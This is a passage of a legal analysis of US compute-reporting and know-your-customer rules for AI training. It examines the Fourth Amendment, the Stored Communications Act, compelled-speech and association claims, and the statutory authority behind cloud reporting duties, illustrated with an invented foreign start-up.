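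*Chatrie*, decided eight weeks after *Blocker*, makes it harder to treat an ordinary opt-in as giving up privacy, but it has not ended the argument that terms of service can have that effect. In July Judge Randolph, concurring in the D.C. Circuit's case, would have held that Google's warnings left Johnson with no reasonable expectation of privacy. He distinguished *Chatrie*, reasoning that storing abuse images is not part of ordinary phone use, and noted that Congress had specifically excluded such images from the statute protecting customers' communications. Neither point easily applies to a company lawfully training a model.

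The wording of cloud contracts also favors the start-up. *Compute Monitoring* reports that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data, and that none expressly provides for the company to monitor content for law enforcement. Amazon reserves the right to disclose content when the law requires it. Under *Blocker*, the government could argue that customers consent to disclosure by accepting this term, but that argument is nearly circular, because the start-up would be challenging the constitutionality of the law that requires disclosure.

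Congress could try to remove the doubt by making every provider put a monitoring clause in its contracts. The start-up could not then get different terms from any provider, much as the railroad workers in *Skinner* could not refuse a test or bargain for an exemption. A court that followed *Skinner* would have good reason to see the clause as further evidence of compulsion. Even a valid clause would bind only the customer who accepted it. It would not bind the people who type prompts into the start-up's chatbot, because they have no contract with the provider.

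## Reporting in bulk without a warrant

The compute provider has Fourth Amendment rights too, and for routine records they are stronger than its customers'. Under the third-party doctrine, the start-up probably can't object when an agency obtains the invoice for its 10,000 chips. But the invoice is one of the provider's business records, and courts have long treated business records as "papers" that the amendment protects. If a regulation required the provider to send an agency such records on all its large customers every month, the provider could ask a court to block it. The leading cases concern banks, hotels and holiday rentals.

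### Cash reports from banks

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury Department require banks to keep records on their customers and report some of their transactions. Under Treasury's regulations, banks had to copy most checks above $100 and report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Internal Revenue Service. Each report gave the customer's name, address, occupation and Social Security number. A bank, a bankers' association, the American Civil Liberties Union and several depositors sued. The trial court upheld the record-keeping requirements but struck down the domestic reporting requirements, because the Act was broad enough for Treasury to demand details of almost every transaction in the country.

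In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both duties by six votes to three. The record-keeping duty was easier to uphold because the records stayed with the banks, and officials could see them only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. The reports, by contrast, went to the government automatically. The Act might have allowed broader reporting, but the Court judged only the regulation Treasury had issued, which covered only "abnormally large transactions in currency". The banks already had much of the information or would have collected it for their own use, and the rest was limited in scope and relevant to a lawful aim. The Court also upheld reports on money crossing the border, where Congress has especially broad power.

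The decision did not settle whether the domestic reports violated the customers' rights. None of the depositors claimed to have made a cash transaction above $10,000, so they couldn't show that the reporting rule affected them. For the same reason, the Court did not decide whether a bank must tell a customer that it has reported her.

Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, agreed with the result but warned that a "significant extension" of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions. He wrote that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that the potential for abuse is acute when officials can get the information without going to a judge. Without these two justices, the majority would have had only four votes.

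Powell's warning became relevant in 2025, when Treasury ordered check cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and California near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. A federal court in Texas granted a preliminary injunction, partly on Fourth Amendment grounds. The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where Restore the Fourth (2025), a civil liberties group, filed a brief supporting the businesses.

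### Hotel registers and precompliance review

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car, room and method of payment, keep the register for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance of precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker reviews the demand before the business faces a penalty for refusing it. An officer could arrest a hotel owner on the spot for refusing, and the Court held that the city could not make owners choose between handing over the register and being arrested.

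The requirement is modest. Officers can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause to believe anyone has broken a rule. The hotel can then ask a judge, or an administrative law judge inside the agency, to cancel it. The Court expected hearings to be rare, but thought the possibility of one would make officers less likely to use inspections as a pretext for harassing a business. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep a register, and the Court left it in place.

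California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to give customers' records to the attorney general on request. Under *Patel*, an operator fined for refusing would have had a strong objection if it had no chance to contest the request first. A requirement only to keep the records would have been much less vulnerable to legal challenge.

Los Angeles also argued that hotels fell under an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect so little privacy that officials may inspect them without a warrant or prior review. The Court replied that it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reads the opinion as narrowing the exception.

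The four industries had a history of close government oversight, while compute providers have had little beyond export controls and the general rules that apply to any large business. A government might still argue that renting out frontier-scale computing is more like selling firearms than running a hotel, because a customer could use it to build something very dangerous. A court that accepted the comparison would also have to find that the government has a substantial interest, that warrantless inspection is necessary to the regulatory scheme, and that the rules are regular and certain enough to replace a warrant. The Los Angeles rule failed the last condition because officers could choose which hotels to search and when. A monthly report that every provider files on the same day would come closer to meeting it.

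### Monthly data on every host

New York State law forbids most apartment rentals of under 30 days unless a permanent resident stays in the home. To catch violators, New York City passed a law in 2018 requiring platforms such as Airbnb to send an enforcement office a monthly report on every short-term rental in the city. Even if no one suspected the host of wrongdoing, the report would have included the address, the host's name and contact details, the number of nights and the fees. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of New York*, Judge Engelmayer (2019) blocked the law a month before it was due to take effect.

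The city contended that the information was about the hosts, who had accepted terms warning them that the platforms might disclose it. Engelmayer held that the records belonged to the platforms too. A platform has its own reasons to keep customer data confidential, since rivals could exploit it and customers might leave if it were disclosed. Warning users about disclosure may weaken their privacy claims, but it does not waive the platform's. A compute provider could make the same argument about its customer list, even if it tells customers in its contracts that it complies with lawful requests.

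Engelmayer thought the platforms were likely to win for two reasons. The first was the lack of precompliance review. A platform that missed a report faced a fine of $1,500 per listing or a year's fees from that listing, whichever was greater, and had no neutral forum in which to object beforehand. He calculated that Airbnb's fines for 2016 would have exceeded $1 billion under the city's initial reading of the law. The city suggested that the lawsuit supplied the review, but the lawsuit tested the law in general, and a platform might later need to argue that a particular month's demand was unreasonable.

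He also found that even with review the law would probably be unreasonable, because its scale was "breathtaking". It would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings in 2016 alone and had no end date. The city had sent the two platforms in the case only 15 subpoenas, so it could hardly show that targeted demands didn't work. By the same logic, he wrote, officials could make credit card companies hand over records of every payment at a New York restaurant to look for unreported income. In the law's favor, it specified exactly what data to send, gave officials no discretion over what to collect, and didn't send anyone into the platforms' offices.

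This was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties settled in 2020. According to iNFOnews, the city agreed to take reports quarterly, and only for listings that offered an entire home or room for three or more guests. Engadget reports that listings also had to reach five nights a quarter to be reported, and that hosts had to consent to the sharing to list. The city still gets names and addresses in bulk, but for fewer people.

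### Company-ownership reports

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a much larger reporting program, requiring more than 30 million companies, most of them small, to tell Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned or controlled them, so that investigators could trace the people behind shell companies. A federal court in Alabama held the Act unconstitutional, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on December 16, 2025 (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). The appeals court held that Congress could pass the Act under its power over interstate commerce and that requiring the reports did not violate the Fourth Amendment.

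By then FinCEN had dropped most of the duty. A March 2025 rule limited the reports to foreign entities, according to Karakashian's *Eleventh Circuit Confirms Constitutionality of the Corporate Transparency Act*. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption for American companies and people permanent (Cohn, *FinCEN ends beneficial ownership reporting*, 2026). The exemptions now cover 99.9 percent of companies, according to Randall's *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (2026).

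Two groups of challengers nevertheless asked the Supreme Court to hear their cases. One petition, from Texas Top Cop Shop (2026) and others, asked whether "suspicionless and warrantless searches" for the sake of "expedient law enforcement" violate the Fourth Amendment. The government urged the Court not to take the dispute because its new rule might make it moot (MLex, *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*). The Court denied both petitions in October 2026, on the first day of its term (MLex, *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*, 2026). The denials were not rulings on the merits, and the possibility of mootness gave the justices a good reason not to decide the question yet.

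The Eleventh Circuit's decision therefore stands, and it helps the government defend bulk collection of identity data. It is weaker support for a monthly report on customers' computing, because a compute provider would be reporting on other people's projects as they progressed, while the companies in that case reported rarely changing facts about themselves.

### The Stored Communications Act

Even if the Constitution allows a bulk report, a federal statute may forbid it. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to limit what companies may disclose about users of their electronic services.

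The Act covers "electronic communication services", which let users send and receive messages, and "remote computing services", which offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Renting out chips online fits the second definition almost word for word. A data center built for a single tenant might fall outside that definition because its operator isn't serving the public. A landlord who supplies only a building and electricity probably falls outside it too, and a developer that trains on its own machines has no customer for the Act to protect.

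A covered provider may not knowingly give a government body "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber or customer" unless an exception applies. The start-up's name, invoice and chip-hours are such records, and an estimate of its total FLOP probably is too. This prohibition may matter most to foreign customers, because they have the weakest constitutional claims. In *Suzlon Energy Ltd. v. Microsoft Corp.* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Act protects foreign citizens' emails stored in the United States, and its reasoning seems to cover a French start-up's account records.

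The exceptions allow disclosure when the customer consents, when the provider needs to disclose to run its service or protect its own property, and when it believes in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. They also allow reports of child sexual abuse material to the national center. Otherwise the government needs legal process. An administrative or grand jury subpoena is enough for basic account details, including names, addresses, login times, IP addresses, payment details and the type of service. For most other records, officials need a warrant or a court order, and to get the order they must present specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. An agency might argue that the number of chips is part of the "type of service", but a FLOP estimate is hard to fit under that heading. A standing instruction to report every large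 customer is not among the listed forms of process.

Courts have already used the Act against bulk reporting. In 2014 the First Circuit held that the Act overrode a Puerto Rico law requiring phone companies to give the government a register of prepaid customers, and a federal court in Oregon blocked Portland's demand for home-rental data on similar grounds. Engelmayer distinguished both cases because New York's law told platforms to obtain hosts' consent, which they could do by notifying hosts that continued use meant agreement. The platforms called this coercion. He thought their argument "colorable" but was not ready to find it likely to succeed, partly because they already made users accept terms about disclosure to governments. Lawmakers could add a similar consent clause to a compute rule, but it would not resolve the provider's own Fourth Amendment objection.

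The Puerto Rico and Portland measures failed because federal law overrides local law. For a federal regulation, the question is whether Congress has given the agency power to require what another statute forbids, because an agency cannot suspend a statute on its own. The January 2024 draft cloud rule rested largely on a 1977 emergency-powers law (Allison and Triolo, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, 2024). That law lets the President require "any person" to provide reports on the transactions it covers, and the government could argue that this power is broad enough to include cloud records.

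This argument would probably fail. The Stored Communications Act is the later and more specific statute, and it permits officials to compel customer records "only" by the means it lists. Courts rarely infer that a general power overrides a specific prohibition. Congress also seems to have thought that mandatory reports needed express permission, because it wrote an exception for reports on abuse images. No court has ruled on a compute report, but an agency that wanted named customers' records every month, without consent or individual legal process, would be wise to ask Congress for an exception first. Until Congress grants one, a provider might face a fine for not reporting or a customer's lawsuit for reporting, though the Act gives it a defense if it relied in good faith on statutory authority.

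### A monthly list of large customers

Suppose an agency orders every American compute provider to send it a monthly list of all customers whose jobs have passed a compute threshold, with their names, payment details, chips, hours and estimated FLOP. The threshold would determine whether and when the start-up appeared on the list. At 40 percent utilization, the start-up would pass a threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days, but it would never appear if the threshold were 10^26.

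The government would rely on *Shultz*, because a job of this size is as unusual among cloud rentals as a $10,000 cash deposit was among bank transactions in 1974, and the provider already has the figures. The list would also be tiny compared with New York's. The Airbnb law covered every rental, whereas a perfectly accurate list would cover only 100 of the 100,000 jobs a year in the earlier invented example. The agency could give a better reason than New York for collecting records in bulk. New York could learn of illegal rentals from neighbors and then send a subpoena, but neighbors wouldn't notice a training run, and an agency cannot subpoena records on a developer it has never heard of.

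Providers would cite *Patel* and *Airbnb* in response. Their argument would be strongest if fines began to accumulate before they could contest a demand. The Supreme Court has never explained how *Patel* fits with *Shultz*, which upheld automatic bank reports without discussing precompliance review, or with the many tax rules that require employers, brokers and banks to report payments they make to other people. A court could read *Patel* as a rule about police inspections on demand and uphold the list even without such review. Engelmayer read it more broadly, treating each monthly report like a new subpoena. An agency could easily avoid the dispute by letting providers object before any penalty applied.

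| Feature of the list | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High enough to catch only exceptional jobs | Low enough to catch ordinary businesses and students |
| Data | Identity, chips and hours from existing records | Customers' content, or the provider's opinion of what a model could do |
| Review | A judge or other neutral official hears objections before penalties begin | Fines start with the first missed report |
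| Discretion | The rule fixes the data and the dates for everyone | Officials decide whom to ask, and for what |
| Onward use | The agency may use the list only to apply its compute rules | Police, other agencies or the public can obtain it |
| Duration | The duty expires unless lawmakers renew it | No end date |
| Statutory basis | Congress has written an exception to the Stored Communications Act | The agency relies on a general power to demand reports |

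The entries on data follow the distinction that *Compute Monitoring* draws between objective figures and subjective assessments. Onward use matters because Engelmayer worried that New York's public-records law might expose the platforms' data to competitors. A rival that saw the start-up on three successive lists could estimate how large its new model was and when to expect it.

Two other designs would avoid most of these problems. In the first, the provider would keep the list and release entries only in response to a subpoena or court order, much as Heim and colleagues propose. *Shultz* supports record-keeping requirements, *Patel* left them in place, and the Stored Communications Act already provides for targeted requests. The drawback is that officials must already know enough to make a targeted request.

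Alternatively, developers could report their own training runs, since the Act restricts disclosure by providers, not customers. Allison and Triolo suggest an international version, in which developers notify their national governments and American cloud companies confirm only that they have done so. The start-up could authorize that confirmation when it signed its rental contract, and the provider would not need to send the government the start-up's chip-hours.

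## Free speech limits on compelled reports and compelled decryption

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not make a driver display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his license plates. A compute provider could cite that case against a duty to write reports on its customers, or against an order to write software that decrypts their data. Customers have a separate claim that identifying them to the government discourages people from joining groups or doing research anonymously.

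### The *Zauderer* test

Courts apply one of three levels of review to laws that compel speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost to add that they might still owe court costs.

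Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information in its commercial speech if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

Lisa Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that routine compute reports would survive a free speech challenge. A customer's name, payment details and amount of compute used are undisputed facts that providers already collect, and national security is a substantial government interest. Providers could object that a malicious customer would evade the rule by splitting one job into several small ones, but Lu expects courts to defer to the government on whether the reports would work.

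*Zauderer* developed from cases about advertising, but a confidential report to the Commerce Department doesn't advertise anything. Judge Koh discussed this mismatch in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report their prices, costs and reasons for large price increases to a state agency. The companies' trade association wanted courts to presume that strict scrutiny applies to any compelled report that isn't commercial speech. Oregon wanted strict scrutiny only for reports that force a company to make a political or ideological statement. Koh preferred Oregon's approach because companies already have to file reports on chemicals, medical devices, executive pay and much else. But she didn't have to choose, because she found that the drug reports were commercial speech and survived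 intermediate scrutiny.

One of the cases she relied on involved a requirement much like a provider's duty to report on its customers. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer objected to a tax form that required him to name clients who had paid in cash. The Eighth Circuit held that the form did not compel speech in the constitutional sense, because he had only to pass on information his clients had given him, not to spread a message he disagreed with.

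### Chip-hours and predictions about a model

The government is in a weaker position when it asks a company for an opinion. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to tell the attorney general twice a year whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A company that left out required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. The trial court thought the reports were factual because a company would only be describing policies it already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), holding that the reporting requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. The court reasoned that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, but its opinions about them are "different in character and kind" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog).

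The court suggested that California could instead ask companies whether they moderated certain categories of speech, without making them define the categories, or ask for a sample of removed posts. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court admitted these alternatives might be unconstitutional too. The opinion therefore gives little guidance to a legislature that wants to write a lawful version.

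In another 2024 decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit considered a requirement that businesses report on whether their online services might harm children. The court thought requiring such judgments "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". A law that made a cloud company decide which customers' models were dangerous would be open to the same objection.

The most useful comparison for compute reports is a ruling of November 9, 2026, on two California climate laws, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. One law requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires companies with more than $500 million to report on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a divided court treated the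 different disclosures as follows:

- Reports on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys (scopes 1 and 2) are commercial speech and probably survive intermediate scrutiny.
- Reports on emissions by suppliers, customers and others outside the company's control (scope 3) are not commercial speech and probably fail strict scrutiny.
- Reports on climate-related financial risk probably fail strict scrutiny too, because they require "subjective ideological assessments".

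According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), scope 3 reports would require a company to collect data from other companies or estimate it from industry averages. The court found neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. The ruling is preliminary and could change on further review.

Courts might treat the parts of a provider's report differently. A provider's invoice records its own operations, even though it also concerns a customer. The January 2024 draft cloud rule asked how customers protected their model weights, which is more like asking a manufacturer about its suppliers' emissions. The draft also required a prediction about whether a model could help with malicious activity.

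| What the provider would report | Closest comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and means of payment | Clients' names on the tax form in *Sindel* | Valid |
| Chips, hours and dates | A company's own emissions | Valid |
| Estimated FLOP | A company's own emissions, though utilization adds some guesswork | Probably valid |
| How the customer protects its weights | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Doubtful |
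| Whether the model could be used maliciously | Climate-risk reports; definitions of hate speech | Probably invalid |

Even the first three entries carry some risk. The court upheld the emissions reports partly because they help investors, while a confidential report to an agency does not inform investors or buyers. It also applied strict scrutiny to the scope 3 figures, even though they are hardly ideological, after deciding they were not commercial speech. If courts treated confidential compute reports the same way, the government would have to justify even a count of chip-hours under strict scrutiny. That would be strange, because it would also threaten many ordinary tax and safety reports, and *Sindel* supports the opposite result. But the risk matters because the Ninth Circuit covers California and Washington, the home states of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

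The government also has an argument for the capability test. The Oregon drug companies had to explain in a narrative why they had raised prices, and the law survived. Whether a model can find flaws in software is a technical question that experts can test, whereas people disagree about what hate speech is for political reasons. A rule limited to defined technical abilities would therefore be easier to defend than the 2024 draft, whose examples of malicious activity included generating disinformation, one of the categories in *X Corp.*

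Lu's objection would remain, since a provider that can't see the model can't be certain what it will do, and a guess is not "purely factual". The government also has an obvious alternative, which is to ask the developer. If the start-up had to report its own safety test results, it would be stating facts about its own product.

The provider has a compelled-speech claim against these reports. The claim is weak if the law requires the provider to report chip-hours, but strong if it requires the provider to predict misuse. The start-up could bring such a claim only if the law required it to file a report itself.

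### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

A pending case may clarify which test applies to AI companies. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train their models, including whether they used synthetic data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026 (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The court found that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between xAI's model and a competitor's (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

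The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief arguing that transparency laws help users make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws, including future ones.

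A defeat for California would hurt compute reporting more than a victory would help it. A victory would be of limited help because the trial court's reasoning depends on customers reading a developer's description of its own product, while a provider's confidential report describes someone else's project and no customer reads it. But if the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a developer's factual summary of its own data, providers would have a much better argument against reporting facts about their customers.

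### Orders to write a decryption tool

If confidential computing keeps the provider from inspecting a customer's model, the government might order the provider to build a backdoor into its own encryption. Lu argues that such an order would compel speech because software is a form of expression.

The idea comes from disputes in the 1990s, when American export rules required a license to publish strong encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to share an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expressive as cryptographers used it. The panel compared programming languages to equations and economic graphs, which also communicate ideas. The decision isn't binding because the court withdrew it later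 that year when it agreed to rehear the case.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reached a similar result for a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. It held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It also said courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. Other courts have since distinguished expressive code from functional code.

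Both men wanted to publish code for others to read, and the government was stopping them. In 2016, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a court had to consider whether the government may order a company to write code. The FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. A federal judge ordered Apple to write software that would bypass some of the phone's security features, so that the FBI could try passcodes until one worked. Apple asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it compelled speech. The FBI then got into the phone another way, and the court never decided the question.

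Cloud providers promise their customers privacy, and Lu argues that the encryption code that carries out those promises expresses the company's position on privacy as well as performing a function. If the government made a company write code to defeat that encryption, the company would have to express the opposite position and contradict its promises. Lu considers such an order content-based, which would trigger strict scrutiny.

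She thinks a general backdoor would fail that test. Safety is a compelling interest, but the backdoor would expose every customer's data when only a small fraction could relate to dangerous AI. It also might not work, because a determined customer could add its own encryption or divide the job among several providers. The FBI asked for help with one phone in one investigation, and the government argued that such a narrow order posed little threat to public debate. A backdoor into all accounts would be much harder to justify, even ignoring its security risks.

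The tailoring part of this argument is convincing, but a court would reach it only if it first accepted that the order compels speech. Several scholars Lu cites, including Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, argue that purely functional code is not expression. A decryption tool gives instructions to a machine, and customers would never read it. If a city made an elevator company install an emergency brake, the company could not object that its engineers had to draw up plans for the brake or that its brochures had praised a different design, because the law would be regulating the elevator. A provider under a backdoor order could also criticize the order, unless the government imposed secrecy.

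Lu replies that code can be functional and expressive at once, as the court accepted in *Junger*. That is true, but many products reflect their makers' values, and the First Amendment doesn't give every manufacturer a right to refuse design rules. The government would also argue that it wants access to data and doesn't care what message the backdoor conveys. If a court agreed, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, which would give the government a better chance of winning.

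The provider's free speech claim would be stronger if an order required it to deceive its customers, because that looks much more like compelled speech than an order to write a program nobody will read. To keep a backdoor secret, for example, a provider or chip maker might have to falsify the remote attestation that the start-up relies on before releasing its keys.

The free speech claim would belong to whichever company had to write the code, which might be the chip maker. The start-up would have to rely mainly on its Fourth Amendment rights in the content. If the order does not compel a false statement, Lu's argument is plausible but untested, and a provider would be unwise to depend on it alone.

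### Customer lists and freedom of association

The start-up has a speech-related claim of its own if the government's records deter people from working with it. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, as part of an effort to expel it from the state. The NAACP refused and faced a $100,000 fine. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the state could not compel disclosure, because people may be afraid to join a group if the government can learn they are members.

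The Court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to file a tax form with the names and addresses of their major donors, and promised to keep the forms confidential. The state said it needed the forms to investigate fraud, but it collected them from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to start an investigation. The Court struck down the requirement six to three. It held that the government must tailor such a demand narrowly to its need, even if the interest is important and the information stays confidential.

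In April 2026 the Court made these claims easier to bring. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious group that counsels pregnant women against abortion. The state wanted donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers so it could ask some of them whether they had been misled about the group's services (Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026)). Lower courts had refused to hear the group's federal lawsuit because no state court had yet ordered the group to comply.

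The justices held unanimously that the subpoena had already injured the group by discouraging donors, so the group could sue in federal court at once (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). Justice Gorsuch wrote that an official demand for donor information is "enough to discourage reasonable individuals from associating with a group" (quoted in Daily Citizen, *SCOTUS Ruling Protects Pregnancy Resource Centers and Donor Privacy*).

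The Supreme Court's holding on New Jersey's subpoena concerns standing, the right to bring a case, and leaves open whether the state could justify the subpoena. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) describes the outcome more broadly, reporting that the state "likely crossed the line into a First Amendment violation".

Most cloud customers would find these cases hard to use. A company that rents 10,000 chips from Amazon is buying a service rather than joining a group to promote a cause, and a list of Amazon's customers reveals little about their beliefs. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised a First Amendment claim in *Shultz* because it feared that bank records would reveal its supporters, but the Court found the claim premature. *First Choice* might help such a group sue earlier today, but only once officials had demanded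 information about its supporters.

The claim would be stronger for a nonprofit that trains open models with donated money and criticizes the government or large AI companies. If a know-your-customer rule required the names of everyone who funded or used its account, the nonprofit could show that the list exposed a group with shared views. Evidence that donors or volunteers had left would help. A cloud provider could not easily make this argument for its customers, because it doesn't represent them the way the NAACP represented its members.

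An individual researcher might instead rely on the right to speak anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. A researcher who trains a small model to test for political bias, and publishes the results under a pseudonym, might fear that a government record would link her name to the work. But an identity check by the cloud provider wouldn't reveal her name to readers, and she has probably already given the provider a payment card. Her claim would be strongest against a rule that required the provider to send her name to an agency automatically.

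A high compute threshold would answer most of these objections. California's vetoed SB 1047 applied to training runs costing more than $100 million, which no anonymous hobbyist could afford. By contrast, the 2021 executive order set no minimum size, so it would cover many people whose work posed no risk. But the order applied only to foreign customers, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A French start-up would have to argue that renting servers in Virginia gave it those rights. Its American provider could still object that the government was compelling the provider itself to speak.

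### Whether training a model is protected activity

The claims so far concern a report, a tool or a list of names. A developer might go further and argue that the First Amendment protects training itself, so any special burden on training needs justification.

Supporters of this view can point out that the freedom to speak includes the steps needed to produce speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) it said that creating and sharing information is speech. A developer chooses its model's training data and which answers to reward, somewhat as an editor decides what to print. If people use the model to write and learn, restricting its training also limits what they can say and read.

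The opposing view is that training is an industrial process. Chips perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations and produce billions of weights that no person can read as a message. Even if the model's later answers deserve protection, not every step in making the model necessarily does. A factory that builds printing presses must obey ordinary safety laws even though the presses are used to produce speech.

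Mark (2025) argues in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, but that this protection does not prevent regulation. This seems right for most compute reporting. A rule that applies at 10^26 operations does not depend on the ideas a model might express, so even a court that thought the First Amendment protected training would probably treat the rule as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny.

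A threshold that depended on the subject of the training data would be more open to challenge. President Biden's revoked order, for example, set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The government could defend the lower threshold as a response to the danger of engineered pathogens. But if training were protected speech, a developer could argue that the government was treating its work differently because of the content of its training data.

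## Who may impose these duties and cut customers off

A reporting duty can comply with the First and Fourth Amendments and still be invalid because the body that imposed it lacked the authority to do so. A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and the President has little independent power over private business inside the country. Congress has never passed a law on compute reporting, so officials have relied on general statutes about foreign emergencies, military supply and exports. A provider or customer can argue that those statutes don't authorize reporting duties.

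### The statutes behind the American rules

| Statute | Measure based on it | What it permits | Confidentiality | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 1977 | January 2024 draft on foreign customers | After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the President may control transactions involving foreign interests and demand records of them | No promise of its own; general federal law on trade secrets applies | Courts decide whether the Act allows a measure; the government says they can't review the emergency itself |
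| Defense Production Act survey power, 1950 | Developer and cluster reports under the 2023 order | The President may demand reports and inspect records, for example to study whether industry can support national defense | Officials must keep information secret if the company asks, unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defense | Ordinary review |
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | November 2026 remote-access rule | Commerce may require licenses for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and records of them | License information stays secret unless Commerce finds release to be in the national interest; Congress can obtain it | The Act excludes ordinary review; constitutional claims and claims of plain overreach remain |

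IEEPA applies only where a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the property involved. This helps explain why the January 2024 draft singled out foreign customers. It is also a weak point for the draft, because providers would have had to question Americans too, if only to find out who was foreign. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, from its controls. An AI model and its outputs arguably qualify, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review.

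The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to reach American companies. The Act's survey power lets officials study the country's industrial capacity, and Commerce argued in its September 2024 draft that the military and its suppliers would need reliable AI models. Critics could reply that studying industry differs from requiring permanent quarterly reports on safety tests. No court ruled on the point before President Trump revoked the order.

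The survey power may no longer be in force. Congress had set most of the Act to expire on September 30, 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* does not list the survey power among the exceptions. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the Act by five years. President Trump invoked the Act on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). This suggests that Congress renewed the Act in some form, but it doesn't prove that the survey power was included. A company that receives a new survey should check the date of the authority behind it.

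### Major questions and the tariff decision

The Supreme Court has made it riskier for agencies to claim new powers under an old statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended a 40-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court's major questions doctrine also requires clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Court has used this reasoning to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people.

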